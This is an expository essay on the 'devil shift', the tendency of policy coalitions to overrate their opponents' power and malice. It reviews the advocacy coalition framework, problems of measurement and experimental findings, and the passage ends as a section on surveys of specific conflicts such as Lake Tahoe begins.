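# The devil shift: how opposing policy coalitions misjudge each other's power and motives

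## What the devil shift is and what would count as evidence for it

The devil shift is the tendency of people in a policy conflict to see their opponents as "stronger and more 'evil' than they actually are". The political scientists Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin introduced the term in *The Devil Shift* (1987). They looked for the effect among 200 people who took part in land-use and water-quality policy at Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, where people had fought over development since the mid-1960s. Other researchers have since looked for it in disputes over Swiss pensions, Swedish wolves, a German railway station and American gun laws.

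The claim matters because strategy depends on a fairly accurate picture of the other side. Sabatier and colleagues pointed out that a group needs to know what its opponents want and what resources they have. Otherwise it may waste money campaigning against people whose plans would do it no harm, commit more to a fight than it needs to, or commit too little and lose. Jervis, in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, started from the same problem between states, whose leaders must judge other governments' intentions and may well get them wrong. Bargaining depends on accuracy too. Thompson and Hastie, in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators arrive expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Negotiators who expect this have little reason to look for a deal that leaves both sides better off.

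People sometimes underrate their opponents instead of overrating them, and the 1987 paper opens with earlier cases of both errors. The Union general George McClellan was so sure that Robert E. Lee had the larger army that he refused to attack, yet most participants in the American Civil War and the First World War seriously underestimated the other side. Thomas Dewey thought so little of Harry Truman's chances in the 1948 presidential election that he barely campaigned. Washington lobbyists in one early study generally considered themselves more successful than their opponents, but when asked to name the most successful lobbyist in town, they tended to name the opponent they had just fought. In a study of public lands, environmentalists and commercial users each believed that the other had captured the agencies in charge, and it is unlikely that both were right.

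The devil shift is the claim that people tend to overestimate their opponents' power, malice, or both. To find evidence for it, a researcher has to show that opponents' mistakes about each other lean in that direction, not just that they make mistakes.

### Coalitions, beliefs and shocks

The idea became part of the advocacy coalition framework, a theory Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s to explain how public policy changes over a decade or more. Researchers still use it. *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025) collects eleven recent case studies, along with proposals for revising the theory.

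The framework starts from the policy subsystem, meaning the people and organisations that regularly try to influence policy on one issue in one territory, such as water policy in California. A subsystem includes legislators, officials and lobbyists, as well as researchers and journalists who specialise in the issue and judges who often rule on it.

These people choose whom to work with based on their beliefs. In *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), Sabatier and Christopher Weible sorted those beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as the weight someone gives to liberty against equality. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole subsystem. At Lake Tahoe, they concern whether to develop the land or preserve it. Secondary beliefs concern narrower matters, on which opponents sometimes agree. A developer and a preservationist at Tahoe might both accept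 limits on building on steep slopes where erosion is severe. Evidence can change secondary beliefs over time, but it rarely changes the other two layers.

An advocacy coalition consists of people from different organisations who share policy core beliefs and coordinate to turn them into policy. Most policy subsystems have two to five coalitions. Some participants instead act as policy brokers, who look for a compromise the coalitions can accept.

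People also filter information through their beliefs, accepting what fits and discounting the rest, so two coalitions can read the same technical report, draw opposite conclusions, and doubt each other's honesty. Sabatier and Weible attributed the devil shift to this filtering and to a tendency to remember defeats better than victories. They also suggested that it helps keep coalitions together. People who agree with a coalition are tempted to let others do the work, but an exaggerated enemy makes that look dangerous. Weible and Nohrstedt, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, similarly say that people under the devil shift overestimate how much inaction will hurt them. This effect on coalitions is plausible, but it was a conjecture when Sabatier and Weible wrote, and they said nobody had tested it.

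Since core beliefs hardly change, Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected large policy changes to start with a shock from outside the subsystem, such as a recession, a change of government or a disaster. One of their examples is the Iranian revolution of 1979, which affected American policy on car pollution through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan. The 2007 version of the framework added shocks from within the subsystem, such as the oil spill at Santa Barbara. Either kind of shock can redistribute money, public support and legal authority among the coalitions, or open a court or legislature that had been closed to one of them. This complicates claims about the devil shift, because when power changes hands, an accurate estimate of an opponent's influence can become badly wrong within months without anyone's psychology having changed.

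### Power, malice and the angel shift

The power dimension of the devil shift concerns opponents' influence on policy. *Dealing with bad guys* (Fischer, Ingold and colleagues, 2015), a study of nine Swiss policy processes, uses Max Weber's notion of power, the chance to enforce one's own preference within a social relationship despite resistance. People show a devil shift on this dimension when they attribute more of this power to an opponent than that opponent actually has.

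Leach and Sabatier (2005), in *To Trust an Adversary*, used the term differently, for the belief that one's opponents wield more power than one's allies. A member of the weaker coalition can hold that belief and be right. Leach and Sabatier found more trust among negotiators who did not hold it, but this finding is about people who feel less powerful than their opponents, and some of those negotiators were presumably right.

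The malice dimension concerns opponents' motives, reasonableness and beliefs, and researchers have defined and measured it less strictly. The Tahoe survey covered the legitimacy of opponents' motives and the reasonableness of their behaviour. Sabatier and Weible's later definition added that people see opponents as less trustworthy than they probably are. Fischer and colleagues kept the word "evil" but measured only whether people exaggerate the distance between their own policy beliefs and their opponents'.

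People can exaggerate how much they disagree with their opponents without wrongly thinking them wicked, and vice versa. A union official might think that employers want to cut pensions by a fifth when they would settle for a tenth, and still consider them decent people. She shows a devil shift on the Swiss measure. Her colleague might know the employers' position exactly but wrongly suspect that they bribed a minister to get it adopted. His view of the employers is darker than hers, but a measure of belief distance would not detect it. In *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, the psychologists Chambers, Baron and Inman found that partisans on abortion and in national politics exaggerate how far their opponents' opinions differ from their own, above all on the values most central to the perceiver's own ideology. This supports the claim that partisans exaggerate disagreement, but it is little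 evidence of whether they wrongly think their opponents wicked.

People who misjudge an opponent's malice do not necessarily misjudge its power. Someone can see an opponent as dishonest but weak, or as honest but unbeatable.

The angel shift is the opposite tendency to exaggerate the influence of one's own side, its virtue or both. Researchers differ on which of these the term covers. Vogeler and Bandelow (2018), in *Mutual and Self Perceptions of Opposing Advocacy Coalitions*, applied it to motives and actions. Katz, in *The Space Between*, measured how far people misjudge the influence of opponents and allies, so the corresponding error there concerns power. Scheetz, Fullerton and colleagues, in *Advocacy Coalitions' Diffuse and Discrete Emotion-Belief Expressions in a Transmission Line Siting*, trace the idea to Leach and Sabatier and describe coalitions that form around compassion for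 allies or confidence in them. The difference matters because a group can exaggerate its virtue without exaggerating its influence. A group that sees itself as the honest underdog, for example, may overrate its virtue and even underrate its strength.

### Disagreement, dislike, error and vilification

Much of what looks like a devil shift from outside is something else, most obviously intense disagreement. A sheep farmer who wants fewer wolves and a conservationist who wants more can fight hard without misjudging each other. Each may know exactly what the other wants and how many votes the other can count on.

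People can dislike their opponents and still understand them perfectly. The advocacy coalition framework has not always made it easy to separate feelings from beliefs, and *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* criticises it for having no separate emotional mechanism. Some recent studies do examine emotion on its own. Scheetz and colleagues coded the emotions that people voiced in news articles about a power line in California. They noted that they measured only expressed emotion, since readers cannot tell from a newspaper quotation what someone feels. Fullerton, Durnová and Weible (2025), in *Characterizing allies and opponents in gender policy debates*, studied the emotions that people ascribe to others. They found that coalitions in an Arkansas dispute over gender-affirming care tended to ascribe more negative emotions to their opponents. Those opponents may have been angry, so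 the finding alone cannot show that anyone misjudged the other side.

People vilify their opponents in public, often on purpose. In research on the narrative policy framework, which deals with the stories that groups tell in policy disputes, Shanahan, Jones and colleagues (2018) list the "devil-angel shift" as one of three narrative strategies. They measure it by how far narrators cast their opponents as villains compared with how far they cast themselves as heroes. By that measure, a group shows an angel shift when it emphasises its own ability to solve the problem and plays down the villains. Merry (2019), in *Angels versus Devils*, likewise studied how interest groups in the gun debate *characterise* their opponents. Sabatier's definition uses *perceive* instead, so it concerns what people think of their opponents rather than what they say about them.

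What people say about an opponent can differ a good deal from what they believe. Fischer and colleagues note that parties and interest groups may try to unite and mobilize their members by exaggerating an opponent's power. A campaign director can tell her board that the industry lacks the votes and, on the same day, sign a fundraising letter calling it unstoppable. She has vilified an opponent whom she judges accurately. Someone else may believe the letter's claims but be too polite to repeat them.

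Only mistaken belief about opponents is a devil shift in the original sense. The other three may contribute to it or result from it. For example, the campaign director may eventually believe her own letters. Even surveys do not isolate belief completely, because an activist can give a researcher the campaign line.

### Three benchmarks and their weaknesses

To show that a devil shift has occurred, a researcher needs to compare what people believe about their opponents with some measure of those opponents' real power, motives or beliefs. Most of the difficulty in this literature comes from choosing that measure.

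The simplest test is to compare a coalition's view of its opponents with the opponents' own account of themselves. Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt (2020), in *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents in Swedish carnivore management*, surveyed members of regional committees that deal with wolves, bears and other large predators. In northern Sweden in 2013, 18 of the 21 people in the hunting coalition named nature conservation among the most powerful influences on policy, while none of the nine in the conservation coalition did. Nilsson and his co-authors count such a difference as a devil shift "by definition". But the figures show only that the two sides disagree about how strong the conservationists are. The hunters may have overrated them, or the conservationists may have underrated themselves, and a group that wants sympathy and donations has some reason to plead weakness.

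Self-description is a better measure of policy beliefs than of motives, since people generally know what they want, although a negotiator may hide it. It is nearly useless for measuring motives because hardly anyone admits to malice. A researcher who took people's denials at face value would find a devil shift even when their opponents' accusations were true.

A second option is to ask everybody in the subsystem which organisations are influential. An organisation's reputational power is the share of participants who name it. Fischer and colleagues used this measure for the power dimension, arguing that participants know better than anyone how powerful their peers are, including any informal and hidden influence that no official record would show. This seems right, but the participants whose perceptions are being tested also help set the standard they are tested against.

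A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the accusing coalition's share of all participants, *r* its average rating of the opponent, and *q* the average rating that everyone else gives. The benchmark is then *sr* + (1 − *s*)*q*, and the measured error is

*r* − [*sr* + (1 − *s*)*q*] = (1 − *s*)(*r* − *q*).

If the accusers make up 60% of the participants, only 40% of their difference from everyone else shows up as error. If the whole subsystem overrates the opponent equally, *r* equals *q* and the measured error is zero. Comparing a group with the average can therefore show that it differs from the rest, but not that they all share a mistake.

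The remaining option is evidence that doesn't rely on people's opinions, such as money, votes or policy outcomes. Researchers could start with the coalition resources that Sabatier and Weible list, which are legal authority, public opinion, information, supporters willing to turn out, money and skilful leadership. But Sabatier and Weible conceded that measuring these resources and adding them up has proved extraordinarily difficult. A rich coalition may also spend its money badly. Policy outcomes can mislead too, even though they seem more direct, because a side can win when the public already agreed with it or when it picks only fights it expects to win. Voting records leave out proposals that someone quietly killed before a vote. The best outside evidence of motives is usually private, such as internal memos, letters and testimony under oath. It rarely surfaces, and does so more often when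 somebody is already under suspicion.

An invented example shows how much the choice can change the answer. A town is deciding whether a quarry may expand. Twenty-four people are involved in the dispute: eight residents who oppose the expansion, four people on the quarry's side, and twelve officials, engineers and reporters who belong to neither camp. Each rates the quarry side's influence over the town's decisions from 0 to 10. Every resident answers 8, everyone on the quarry's side answers 5, and each of the other twelve answers 9. The average is (8 × 8 + 4 × 5 + 12 × 9) ÷ 24 = 8. The town's records show that the quarry won nine of its last ten disputed permits.

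| Benchmark | Quarry side's power | Residents' rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quarry side's own rating | 5 | 8 | Overestimate of 3: a devil shift |
| Average of all 24 participants | 8 | 8 | No error |
| Permit record, counting each win as a point | 9 | 8 | Underestimate of 1 |

The residents' ratings are the same in every row. The answer also depends on whom the researcher interviews. If she had left out the twelve people in neither camp, the average would have fallen to 7, and a devil shift of one point would have appeared. The permit record can't settle the question either, because nine wins in ten need not equal a 9 on the scale, and the quarry may have applied only where it expected to succeed.

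Now suppose the residents also believe that the quarry's managers are hiding measurements of dust in the air. The managers deny it and describe themselves as responsible neighbours. Judged against that description, the residents show a devil shift on the malice dimension. Then a court orders the company to open its files, which show that the managers did withhold the measurements. The residents' hostile judgment was accurate, so it was not a devil shift, however angry they were. A resident who also believed that the managers *wanted* children to fall ill might still be wrong, if the managers only wanted to avoid the cost of new filters.

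## Why people in a conflict misjudge their opponents: the argument and the experiments

Sabatier and his co-authors expected opponents to exaggerate each other's power and malice because of how people remember, see themselves and organise. Fischer and colleagues later restated this reasoning, which consists of claims that experiments can test separately.

### How the error is supposed to arise

The argument begins with the tendency to remember defeats better than victories. Most participants in politics also lose more often than they win, and a lobbyist who mainly remembers losing will come to think that the other side always wins. This predicts that people will exaggerate their opponents' power, but not that they will see them as malicious, since a person can lose many times to someone she respects.

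People exaggerate their opponents' malice because of how they see themselves. Most people consider themselves fair-minded and find it hard to think equally well of those who oppose them. If fair-minded people could look at the same facts and disagree, one's own position might be wrong, so it is more comfortable to suppose that opponents are biased or selfish. Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) describe such views in the American dispute over affirmative action, where supporters tend to see opponents as reactionaries who want to reverse racial progress, and opponents tend to see supporters as people who would sacrifice standards and fairness to benefit minorities.

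Losing a policy dispute also harms people. A family that may no longer build on its land has reason to resent the people who campaigned for the ban, and may conclude that they meant to hurt the family. Losers should therefore be the most likely to exaggerate their opponents' malice. They may also become more united, which makes the other coalition's views seem further from their own than they are.

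Leaders who exaggerate the enemy to hold their members together make the misjudgment worse if the members believe them. This mainly predicts that members will overestimate the enemy's power, because people don't fear a powerless enemy, though leaders can also exaggerate the conflict itself.

Finally, people who mistrust their opponents talk to them less, and so miss evidence that might correct their view of them. This lack of contact preserves errors about opponents' power and malice, even when it did not cause them. Fischer and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which conflict and misperception reinforce each other. They expected it to be worst in old disputes over economic and social policy, where coalitions have defended opposing world views for decades.

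An example with invented numbers shows how a small yearly error can become a large, lasting one among people who rarely meet. Suppose each year's quarrels add two points of error to a coalition's picture of its opponents, and contact removes a fifth of the accumulated error. The error settles at ten points, where contact removes as much each year as the quarrels add. If mistrust then halves the effect of contact, so that it removes only a tenth each year, the error climbs to twenty. It would grow without limit only if contact kept shrinking as the error rose.

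### Defeat and perceived power

The claim about memory rests on loss aversion, the idea that people care more about avoiding a loss than about making a gain of the same size. Psychologists now disagree about how general this is. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses*, note that researchers long treated loss aversion as a fundamental regularity, but evidence against this view has accumulated. Scientific American's *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy* adds that caring more about a loss is often rational. Someone who would lose her home if she lost $10,000, but would only take an extra holiday if she gained it, has good reason to worry more about the loss. So does a small developer who would go bankrupt if one permit were refused.

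The devil shift doesn't depend on loss aversion, though. Loss aversion concerns how people value outcomes when they choose, whereas the argument for the devil shift assumes that they remember past defeats too well and infer too much from them about the other side's strength. A person can dread losing and still remember wins and losses accurately.

*Psychologists reveal the "opposer's loss effect"* (Dolan, 2025) reports a finding that comes a little closer. In elections and in sport, people who preferred a side mainly because they disliked the alternative reacted more negatively when their side lost than people who simply liked their own side. If this carries over to policy, defeats should hurt most in disputes where people organise against an enemy. But the finding doesn't show that people who feel worse about a defeat also think the winner is stronger. A direct test would show people identical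 records of wins and defeats, then ask them some weeks later what they remembered and how powerful they thought the other side was. The closest evidence from real disputes is correlational, such as the data on policy loss in a survey of New York's fracking conflict.

So the step in the argument that is supposed to explain why people exaggerate their opponents' power has little direct experimental support. Psychologists have done much more work on disagreement and motives.

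### Exaggerated disagreement

The best-known experiments start from what psychologists call naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is and that any reasonable person would see it the same way. Someone with this conviction tends to attribute disagreement to the other person's ideology or self-interest.

In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) tested how this affects people's picture of a dispute. They recruited 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life students from campus groups and described six women who had decided to have an abortion, including one after a rape and another after a casual affair. The students rated their sympathy for each woman, then guessed how typical Stanford partisans on each side would answer. A second questionnaire, on facts about abortion and the likely effects of restricting it, went to a psychology class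 in which 66 students called themselves strongly pro-choice and 22 strongly pro-life.

| Question | Actual gap between the sides | Gap pro-choice students expected | Gap pro-life students expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy for the women (points on the rating scale) | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Share of abortions in the first ten weeks (percentage points) | 12.5 | 19.2 | 21.6 |
| Week in which a fetus becomes viable (weeks) | 2.8 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
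| Agreement that restrictions would do harm (percentage points) | 19.4 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| Agreement that restrictions would have benign effects (percentage points) | 36.8 | 32.2 | 26.4 |

Both sides overestimated the gap on the first four questions, although some of the pro-life students' errors were small enough to be due to chance. They slightly underestimated the gap on the last question, about whether more people would use birth control and adopt unwanted babies, but this error was not statistically significant.

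It is less clear that the students misjudged the other side because it was the enemy. Pro-choice students underestimated how much sympathy pro-life students had for the women, but so did the pro-life students themselves. In a second study, Robinson and colleagues asked 23 liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral students about the death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man killed by a car in 1986 as he fled a group of white pursuers in Howard Beach, New York. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for interpretations more hostile to the pursuers. Liberals and conservatives differed by 9 points. Liberals expected a gap of about 37 points and conservatives one of 36, and even the neutral students expected 41.

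The argument from self-image does not easily explain this result. The neutral students had no side to protect and no opponents to look down on, yet they misjudged the partisans just as badly. Robinson and colleagues concluded that the error comes from how people in general see partisans, rather than from being partisan.

Other answers fit the argument better. In the abortion study, pro-life students rated the influence of general political orientation at 2.2 out of 7 for their own views, 4.4 for their side's views and 5.1 for the pro-choice side's. They thought it influenced them much less than it influenced their opponents, but most of that difference was between themselves and their own side.

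People do not always exaggerate how extreme their opponents are. Sabatier and colleagues cite work by Brady and Sniderman in which conservatives overestimated how liberal liberals were, but liberals made the opposite error to the devil shift and underestimated how conservative conservatives were.

### Love for us, hatred for them

The malice dimension includes motives as well as disagreement. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) randomly assigned 285 American Democrats and Republicans to explain why either their own party or the other one engages in conflict. Participants rated their own party's love for its members at 4.47 and its hatred of the other party at 3.63. Ratings for the other party were nearly the reverse, at 3.53 for love and 4.56 for hatred. This pattern accounted for 23% of the variation in ratings once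 the analysis had set other factors aside.

Waytz and colleagues then asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why many people on both sides supported violence across the Gaza border. Again, each side attributed its own support more to love than to hatred, and the other side's more to hatred than to love. The researchers call this a bias, but specify that they mean a tendency in people's answers, not an error. To look for errors, one can compare each side's view of the other with the other's view of itself.

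Palestinians rated Israeli hatred at 3.45, whereas Israelis rated it at 2.30, so by the Israelis' own account Palestinians overestimated it. Israelis rated Palestinian hatred at 3.27, almost the same as the Palestinians' own rating of 3.29. But Israelis rated Palestinian love at 2.23, whereas Palestinians rated it at 3.34. Much of the Israelis' apparent error therefore came from underestimating love as a Palestinian motive.

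People tend to describe their own motives favorably, so the other side's accusations may be partly right. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm measured what people did instead of asking them about their motives. They gave sports fans and supporters of political parties money that they could keep, spend on helping their own group, or use against a rival group. Earlier research had suggested that love of one's own group was the main motive in such games, but Weisel and Böhm found that hatred of the rival group mattered too. How much it mattered depended on how strong the enmity was, whether the conflict was a moral one, and whether using the money against rivals meant inflicting a loss or only withholding a benefit.

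The love and hate pattern itself is robust. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found it among 635 American partisans in 2018 and another 641 in 2019, and again three months later among 500 people from the 2019 sample. It accounted for 26% of the variation in each of the first two surveys and 32% in the follow-up.

Hughes and Stewart also measured how threatened people felt by the other party. Those who felt more threatened judged its motives more harshly, but they didn't judge their own party's motives any more favorably. Perceptions of power and malice may be connected here, because the threat questionnaire included statements such as that the other party "holds too many positions of power". People who think their opponents are dangerous may come to think them hateful, or the other way round. The surveys can't show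 which comes first, although people who felt more threatened at the first survey tended to make harsher judgments three months later.

A further experiment by Waytz and colleagues casts doubt on whether these ratings, or any unpaid survey answers about opponents' motives, measure what people believe. The researchers offered some of 331 Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party accurately. Unpaid participants gave the other party 5.27 for hatred and 3.89 for love. Those offered money gave it 4.35 for hatred and 4.70 for love, reversing the usual pattern. The money may have made people think harder. Alternatively, the unpaid participants may have been expressing dislike of the other party rather than what they really thought, or those offered money may have guessed that an accurate answer meant whatever the other party would say about itself.

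### Convenient beliefs about greed

If people think badly of their opponents to protect their self-image, they should do it most when it excuses something they want to do. Economists have tested this prediction in games played for real money.

*On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber, 2019) reports an experiment in Zurich with 80 pairs of players, who started with ten chips each. The first player could take chips from the second. The second could then take chips back, at a cost, but only with what he had left. A first player who expected the second to be greedy could protect herself by taking everything, and one who just wanted the chips could justify taking them by telling herself that the second player was greedy. Another 80 people, who had nothing to gain from either player's choices, predicted what the second players would do. Everyone earned a bonus for guessing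 correctly.

The first players were no more cynical than the neutral observers. On average, they expected the second player to take 6.7 chips from them if they took nothing. The observers expected 6.3, and the second players actually took 5.6, but these differences were small enough to be chance. However, the 50 first players who took everything had expected to lose an average of 8.2 chips if they held back, while the other 30 had expected to lose 4.2. So many first players did think too badly of the other player, and they were the ones who took everything. The experiment doesn't show whether expecting greed led them to take the chips or whether they expected greed because they already wanted to take them.

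An earlier study by Di Tella and colleagues seemed to have found the bias that the Zurich experiment did not. In their game, an allocator divided tokens between herself and a seller, who could secretly accept a bribe that made all the tokens worth less. Some allocators could take up to eight tokens and others only two, and those who could take more believed that more sellers were corrupt. Ging-Jehli and colleagues repeated the game in Switzerland with 212 people and found the same difference. But the result looked different when they compared the beliefs with what sellers had done.

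| Experiment | Corrupt sellers, as estimated by allocators who could move two tokens | Corrupt sellers, as estimated by allocators who could move eight | Sellers who were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Tella and colleagues, first version | 49% | 69% | 75% |
| Di Tella and colleagues, second version | 48% | 64% | 66% |
| Swiss replication | 33% | 47% | 42% |

The people with the stronger motive for cynicism were about right. Those with less to gain from it were too generous.

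Ging-Jehli and colleagues offer a simple model to explain this. A player takes a share *x* of some money and leaves 1 − *x* to a counterpart. She cares about the counterpart's payoff, with a weight *H* if he is deserving and a smaller weight *L* if he is not. The true probability that he is undeserving is *p*, and she can talk herself into a different belief, *b*. She chooses *x* and *b* to maximise

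*v*(*x*) + [*bL* + (1 − *b*)*H*] · *v*(1 − *x*) + *P*(|*b* − *p*|) − *C*(|*b* − *p*|),

where *v* is the value of money, *P* the bonus for accuracy, which shrinks as the belief moves away from the truth, and *C* the mental cost of deceiving herself, which grows. Raising *b* by a small amount lowers the middle term at a rate of (*H* − *L*) · *v*(1 − *x*). Thinking worse of the counterpart than he deserves therefore never makes her better off. It is pleasanter to give money to someone who deserves it. The more she can take, the less she leaves him, and the weaker her reason to flatter him becomes. She loses her illusions about him but doesn't acquire a false grievance.

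This is good evidence that self-interest doesn't automatically make people see their opponents as villains, but it is weaker evidence about policy conflicts. The players were strangers with no history, they had no allies who might approve of them for thinking the worst of their opponents, and they earned money for accuracy. A lobbyist may gain more from her colleagues' approval than from judging her opponents accurately.

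### The strong feel threatened too

The original argument is mostly about losers. If losing makes opponents look worse, the more powerful side should have the calmest view of its opponents. In *The Damocles Delusion*, a study of how people perceive threats between states, Pomeroy (2025) found nearly the opposite.

Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour was about to build a nuclear bomb and had a 10% chance of eventually using it against them. Some read that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour, and others that the two were about equal. Those with the powerful country rated the neighbour 0.25 points more threatening on a scale from 0 to 10. In a similar experiment with 1,434 Americans, those who led a powerful country were more inclined to think the neighbour had aggressive intentions than those who led a weak one, by 0.24 points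 on a seven-point scale. They were also much more willing to attack, by 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. He thinks this happens because feeling powerful makes people rely on gut feeling and prior beliefs, which tend to exaggerate danger.

The effects on perceived threat are small, and earlier experiments had conflicting results. Pomeroy cites one by Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero in which stronger parties perceived less military threat. In his own experiment, the participants cast as powerful leaders also read that an attack would have a 90% chance of stopping the bomb, compared with 10% or less for the others, so the prospect of an easy strike may have changed how they thought about the neighbour.

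Still, Pomeroy's results make it harder to argue that people exaggerate their opponents' malice only because they have lost to them. The results suggest that a coalition may go on suspecting its opponents after it has started winning. The experiments didn't test whether losers resent opponents who harm them, because no participant had lost anything. They also didn't test whether people overestimate their opponents' power, because Pomeroy told participants how strong the neighbour was.

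### What competition does, and what contact does

The last step in the argument is that conflict and mistrust make errors persist. In *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, Lees and Cikara (2019) studied errors in people's beliefs about what the other side thinks of their own side's actions. In one experiment, 408 Americans read about a party trying to change a rule at the other's expense, for instance by making a governor from the other party disclose his taxes. Some read about their own party doing this and guessed how much members of the other party would dislike it. Others read about the other party doing it to theirs and said how much they disliked it.

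The guesses were far too high. Lees and Cikara report an odds ratio of 4.5 for dislike, which means that if actual dislike had averaged 50 on their 100-point scale, the average guess would have been about 82. Participants who read only about "Party A" and "Party B", without knowing which was theirs, overestimated hostility almost as much. This is consistent with Robinson's findings on neutral students, and again suggests that people generally think political conflict is worse than it is.

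When Lees and Cikara reversed the stories, so that a party gave up an advantage, the error disappeared, and the 499 participants judged quite accurately how much the other side would welcome the gesture. So people misread their opponents when the two sides are competing, as the vicious cycle requires, but not in every situation.

A similar experiment on men and women shows that a pessimistic guess about the other side can be accurate. Among 286 participants, men and women expected about the same amount of opposition from each other to changes that would disadvantage the other sex, such as opening a single-sex school choir to everyone. The women overestimated the men's opposition. The men's estimates were about right, but only because the women objected more than the men did.

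Contact can help in some settings. For example, the negotiators Thompson and Hastie studied learned about possible joint gains while they negotiated. But *Misperceiving negotiation counterparts* found that negotiators tend to attribute each other's conduct to personality when it mostly follows from their bargaining positions. A buyer who starts low because her budget is small seems disagreeable to the seller. He may then treat her that way and get a disagreeable reply, which seems to confirm his judgment. Contact through hard bargaining may therefore reinforce the cycle.

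The claim about leaders is really a claim about organisations, so experiments on individuals can't do much to test it. Fischer and colleagues base the claim on research into interest groups and social movements.

### Correcting beliefs about opponents

If mistaken beliefs drive hostility, correcting them should reduce it. Lees and Cikara found that the people who most overestimated the other party's dislike were also more likely to believe that it was being deliberately obstructive. When participants learned how inaccurate their guesses were, their negative beliefs about the other party's motives declined, especially among those whose guesses were furthest off. In *The general fault in our fault lines* (2021), Ruggeri and colleagues repeated two of these experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using a political division that mattered in each country. Both the error and the benefit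 of correcting it appeared broadly across the countries.

There is less evidence about how long such corrections last. Mernyk and colleagues tested one around the 2020 American presidential election and the attack on the Capitol that followed. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (2022) reports that Democrats and Republicans both overestimated the other party's support for political violence, by between 245% and 442%. A short correction reduced people's own support for violence by 34% in one experiment and their willingness to take part in it by 44% in another. These reductions are proportional, and few people supported violence to begin with. Support was still lower about a month later, which is a fairly long time for a correction of a few sentences to have an effect.

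Paying people for accuracy had a smaller effect on attitudes. In the experiment by Waytz and colleagues, it raised optimism about a successful resolution from 3.14 to 3.52, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Among 498 Israelis in another of their studies, those who attributed more hatred to Palestinians were less willing to negotiate, but the correlation was only −0.23. Beliefs about motives seem to influence willingness to compromise, but they are probably not the main influence.

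All these corrections concern how malicious people think their opponents are. An activist who learns that her opponents dislike her less than she thought can still believe that they run the government. Correcting her would also be harder in a real dispute. The experimenters had survey figures on the other party's opinions, but in a fight over a quarry the figures would probably come from someone one side already distrusts.

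### Is it about opponents at all?

People may think too badly of everyone, not just their opponents. *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* (Dolan, 2026) describes an analysis by Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad of 11 experiments in which 7,340 people could earn a small bonus by lying anonymously. In most of the experiments, participants guessed a die roll in their heads and then reported whether they had been right. Chance determines how many guesses should be correct, so the researchers could work out what share of participants had lied. Participants overestimated that share by 13.6 percentage points on average, even though they had no opponent in the experiments.

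Suppose environmental campaigners believe 44% of industry lobbyists would lie in such a game, when the true figure is 30%. They overestimate their opponents' dishonesty, which fits the definition of the devil shift. But if they would also say 44% about other environmentalists, the policy conflict does not explain the error. To attribute the error to the conflict, a researcher would have to subtract the error that people make about their own side, or about strangers.

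Lees and Cikara asked some people in a nationally representative sample of 536 Americans how much the other party would dislike an action against it, and asked others how much members of their own party would dislike an action by the other party. People overestimated both, but they overestimated the other party's dislike more. If actual dislike had averaged 50 out of 100, the results would correspond to guesses of about 58 for one's own party and 68 for the other. By this reckoning, a little under half of the error about opponents was general pessimism, and the rest was specific to the other party.

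The general pessimism isn't constant either. Neutral observers in the Swiss bribery game thought 46% of sellers would be corrupt, and 42% were. People seem to judge strangers well in some situations and badly in others, so a comparison group has to answer the same question as the partisans.

Martuza and his co-authors also tried correcting the general error by telling some of 981 adults that about 70% of people behave honestly in such tests. Those adults then expressed more trust in others and less cynicism. Among 741 managers, the same information reduced support for workplace surveillance in five of six imagined cases. Nobody has yet checked whether the information changes what managers do.

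### Would professionals do better?

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public who answered questions online. People who work on a policy for years know far more about their opponents, meet them in hearings, and can lose votes or waste their budgets by misjudging them. If a small bonus can reverse people's ratings of the other party, having a career at stake might make a lobbyist's judgment considerably more accurate. But professionals' identity and income also depend more on the conflict, and many of them work for organisations that benefit when the other side seems frightening.

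The little evidence available doesn't suggest that experience corrects these misjudgments. The students from campus groups in the abortion study were activists of a sort, and they also exaggerated disagreement. Experience managing people didn't seem to teach managers how honest people are either, at least in the die-rolling game. The 285 managers Martuza and his co-authors surveyed, who included directors and vice presidents, guessed that 55% of people would lie, which was 25 points too high.

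Pomeroy reanalysed 2020 interviews with 245 members of the Russian elite, including officials, military officers and legislators. Those who thought Russia had grown stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. Ordinary people with powerful imaginary countries had shown a similar pattern. But Pomeroy had no measure of how threatening Russia's opponents really were, so the interviews can't show whose perceptions were wrong.

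## Surveys of single conflicts: Lake Tahoe, Jakarta, Stuttgart and New York

Researchers have looked for the devil shift among participants in four bitter policy conflicts, over land in California and Nevada, water in Indonesia, a railway station in Germany and gas drilling in New York State.

### Lake Tahoe

When Sabatier and colleagues planned their survey, they had little earlier research to draw on, and its findings conflicted. Japanese leaders underestimated American strength in the Second World War, and John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, underestimated the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Yet there is evidence that Hitler judged his opponents' strength accurately at the start of the war. A second study of lobbyists contradicted the Washington one, finding that lobbyists often considered themselves weaker than their opponents.

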